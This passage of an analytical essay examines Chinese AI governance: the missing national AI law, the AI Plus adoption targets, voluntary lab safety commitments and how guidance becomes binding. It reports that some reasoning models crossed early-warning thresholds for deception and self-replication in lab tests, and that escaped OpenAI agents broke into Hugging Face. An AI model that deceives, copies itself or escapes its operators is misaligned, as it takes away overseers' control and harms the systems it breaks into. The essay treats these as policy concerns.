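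Outside checks are also limited. AsiaOne reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and describe a role for outside researchers in testing open models. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. An outside assessor may find problems the company missed, but a company that chooses and pays its assessor can choose a lenient one.

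### The missing AI law

China still had no national law devoted to AI in early November 2026, Caixin reported. The State Council had put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023. In its 2026 plan, it promised that comprehensive AI legislation "will be accelerated", according to the National Law Review. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, made a similar promise and also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

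The next day, leaders of the national legislature heard reports on bills about water, Antarctica, cross-border corruption and public-interest lawsuits. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) lists only one item specifically about AI, the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China was therefore closer to ratifying an agreement to create an international AI body than to passing its own AI law.

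The delay is partly deliberate. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance"), a report for the Shanghai conference in July, that China and the United States both avoid legislating too early because they do not want to restrict innovation. China instead issues separate rules or standards for each use, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots that imitate people. Local governments have been passing or drafting AI laws, and Liaowang, a Xinhua magazine, describes these laws as exploratory steps toward national rules on AI safety.

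Regulating AI by use lets officials respond quickly to problems they can see. It works less well for a danger that comes from a model's general abilities, because no single use causes it. Zhang Linghan's proposal would fill this gap by giving developers heavier duties above a capability threshold. Caixin's report of Wang Ruomeng's promises does not mention such a threshold.

### AI Plus

The government has been much more precise about how much AI it wants people to use. The State Council's AI Plus policy, issued in August 2025 and translated by CSET as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents, intelligent devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

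The Cyberspace Administration of China calls the agent guidelines a concrete measure for carrying out AI Plus. The guidelines, which warn about losing control of agents, are therefore also meant to get more people using them. This is what coordinating development and security means in practice, and only development has a numerical target.

Zheng Shanjie, who heads the planning agency, cited a projection in March 2026 that AI-related output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Later that year his agency's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30%, and that China's AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times that of a year earlier. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* ("Planning Agency: Speed Up the AI Law and Respond to AI's Impact on the Economy and Jobs") also quotes Jiang calling for stronger risk monitoring.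 In November, planning officials said they would deepen AI Plus through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

The government could set a target for safety too, such as the share of advanced models that outside experts must test before release. Without one, a provincial official can show progress on adoption much more easily than on safety. The Party addressed a similar imbalance over pollution by holding officials responsible for environmental damage as well as growth.

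Adoption targets do not necessarily make loss of control more likely. A factory that uses an existing model to inspect parts adds little to that risk. AI Safety in China interprets the Five-Year Plan as a shift from frontier research towards practical use, and a government that mainly wanted superintelligence would set different targets. But the more deeply companies build agents into energy, finance and transport, the more damage an agent could do if people lost control of it.

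### What Chinese laboratories do

Some Chinese developers have made safety commitments that go beyond their legal duties. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and 17 companies signed the Chinese pledge of December 2024. Both are voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would risk its reputation but would not be fined.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. The laboratory tested models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. These tests address loss of control much more directly than anything in Chinese law. They are more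 than a year old, however, and by August 2026 Concordia AI's monitoring platform was reporting much higher risks.

Independent comparisons have rated Chinese developers poorly on safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave none of the three Chinese companies it graded (Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba) more than a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. But two American companies, xAI and Meta, did about as badly as the Chinese ones, so nationality cannot fully explain the low grades. The institute also relies heavily on what companies publish, which puts those that disclose little at a disadvantage.

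Moonshot is a rare example of a Chinese company that has made a model less capable for the sake of safety. In October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse.

The decision is also relevant to loss of control, since a model that is worse at hacking should be less able to break out of a test environment. But this kind of protection may not last if a developer publishes the model's weights, because other people can then train the missing material back in.

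Removing such abilities also makes models less useful to defenders. After escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack because more restricted American models were less useful, AsiaOne reports.

### Whether anyone has stopped a model

None of the official documents or news reports discussed here describes a Chinese regulator or company delaying or stopping a model because people might lose control of it. This does not prove it has never happened, because a company might hold back a model without announcing it.

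Chinese officials do intervene in the AI industry for other reasons. Tse points out that regulators have taken thousands of non-compliant AI products off the market. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, China Policy interprets this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. Officials probably have enough power over companies to stop a dangerous model if they wanted to.

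### Soft rules that later harden

The voluntary documents are worth taking seriously because Chinese regulators often begin with advice and make it binding once they know what works. Sheehan and Singer expect regulators to turn the AI Safety Governance Framework into binding standards and regulations much faster than the United States would with its own voluntary guidance. Only four months after the framework's first version appeared, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it.

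In about two years, voluntary guidance on labelling AI-generated content became a duty that regulators could enforce. TC260 issued a guide to marking text, images, sound and video made by AI in August 2023. In March 2025 four government agencies issued binding rules, accompanied by a mandatory national standard, and both took effect that September. Companies now have to add labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden ones in a file's data.

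Voluntary guidance can become mandatory, as it did for labelling, but labelling had an advantage because its guide explained how to meet an existing legal duty. Rules on deepfakes that took effect in January 2023 already required labels on content that might mislead the public. Official guidance has covered loss of control since September 2024, which is longer than labelling took to go from guide to mandatory standard, yet developers still have no general legal duty to test for it.

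Labels are also much easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a video carries one, but testers do not agree on how to prove that a model would never evade its operators. The state already had a strong interest in controlling content, and the public could see the harm deepfakes did.

Waiting for rules to become binding is also riskier when the harm may be irreversible. Yao Xu and colleagues apply the Collingridge dilemma to AI. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time the effects are clear, society depends on it too much to change course easily. They add that experts cannot agree on what AGI is, so governments might not notice its arrival until it is too late to prepare. By contrast, two years of unlabelled videos did limited damage, and regulators could still correct the problem afterwards.

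This is most likely to change through the mandatory standards that the agent guidelines propose. A standard requiring developers to test models for escape and self-copying, both in the laboratory and before release, would give precautions against loss of control the kind of legal backing that labelling already has.
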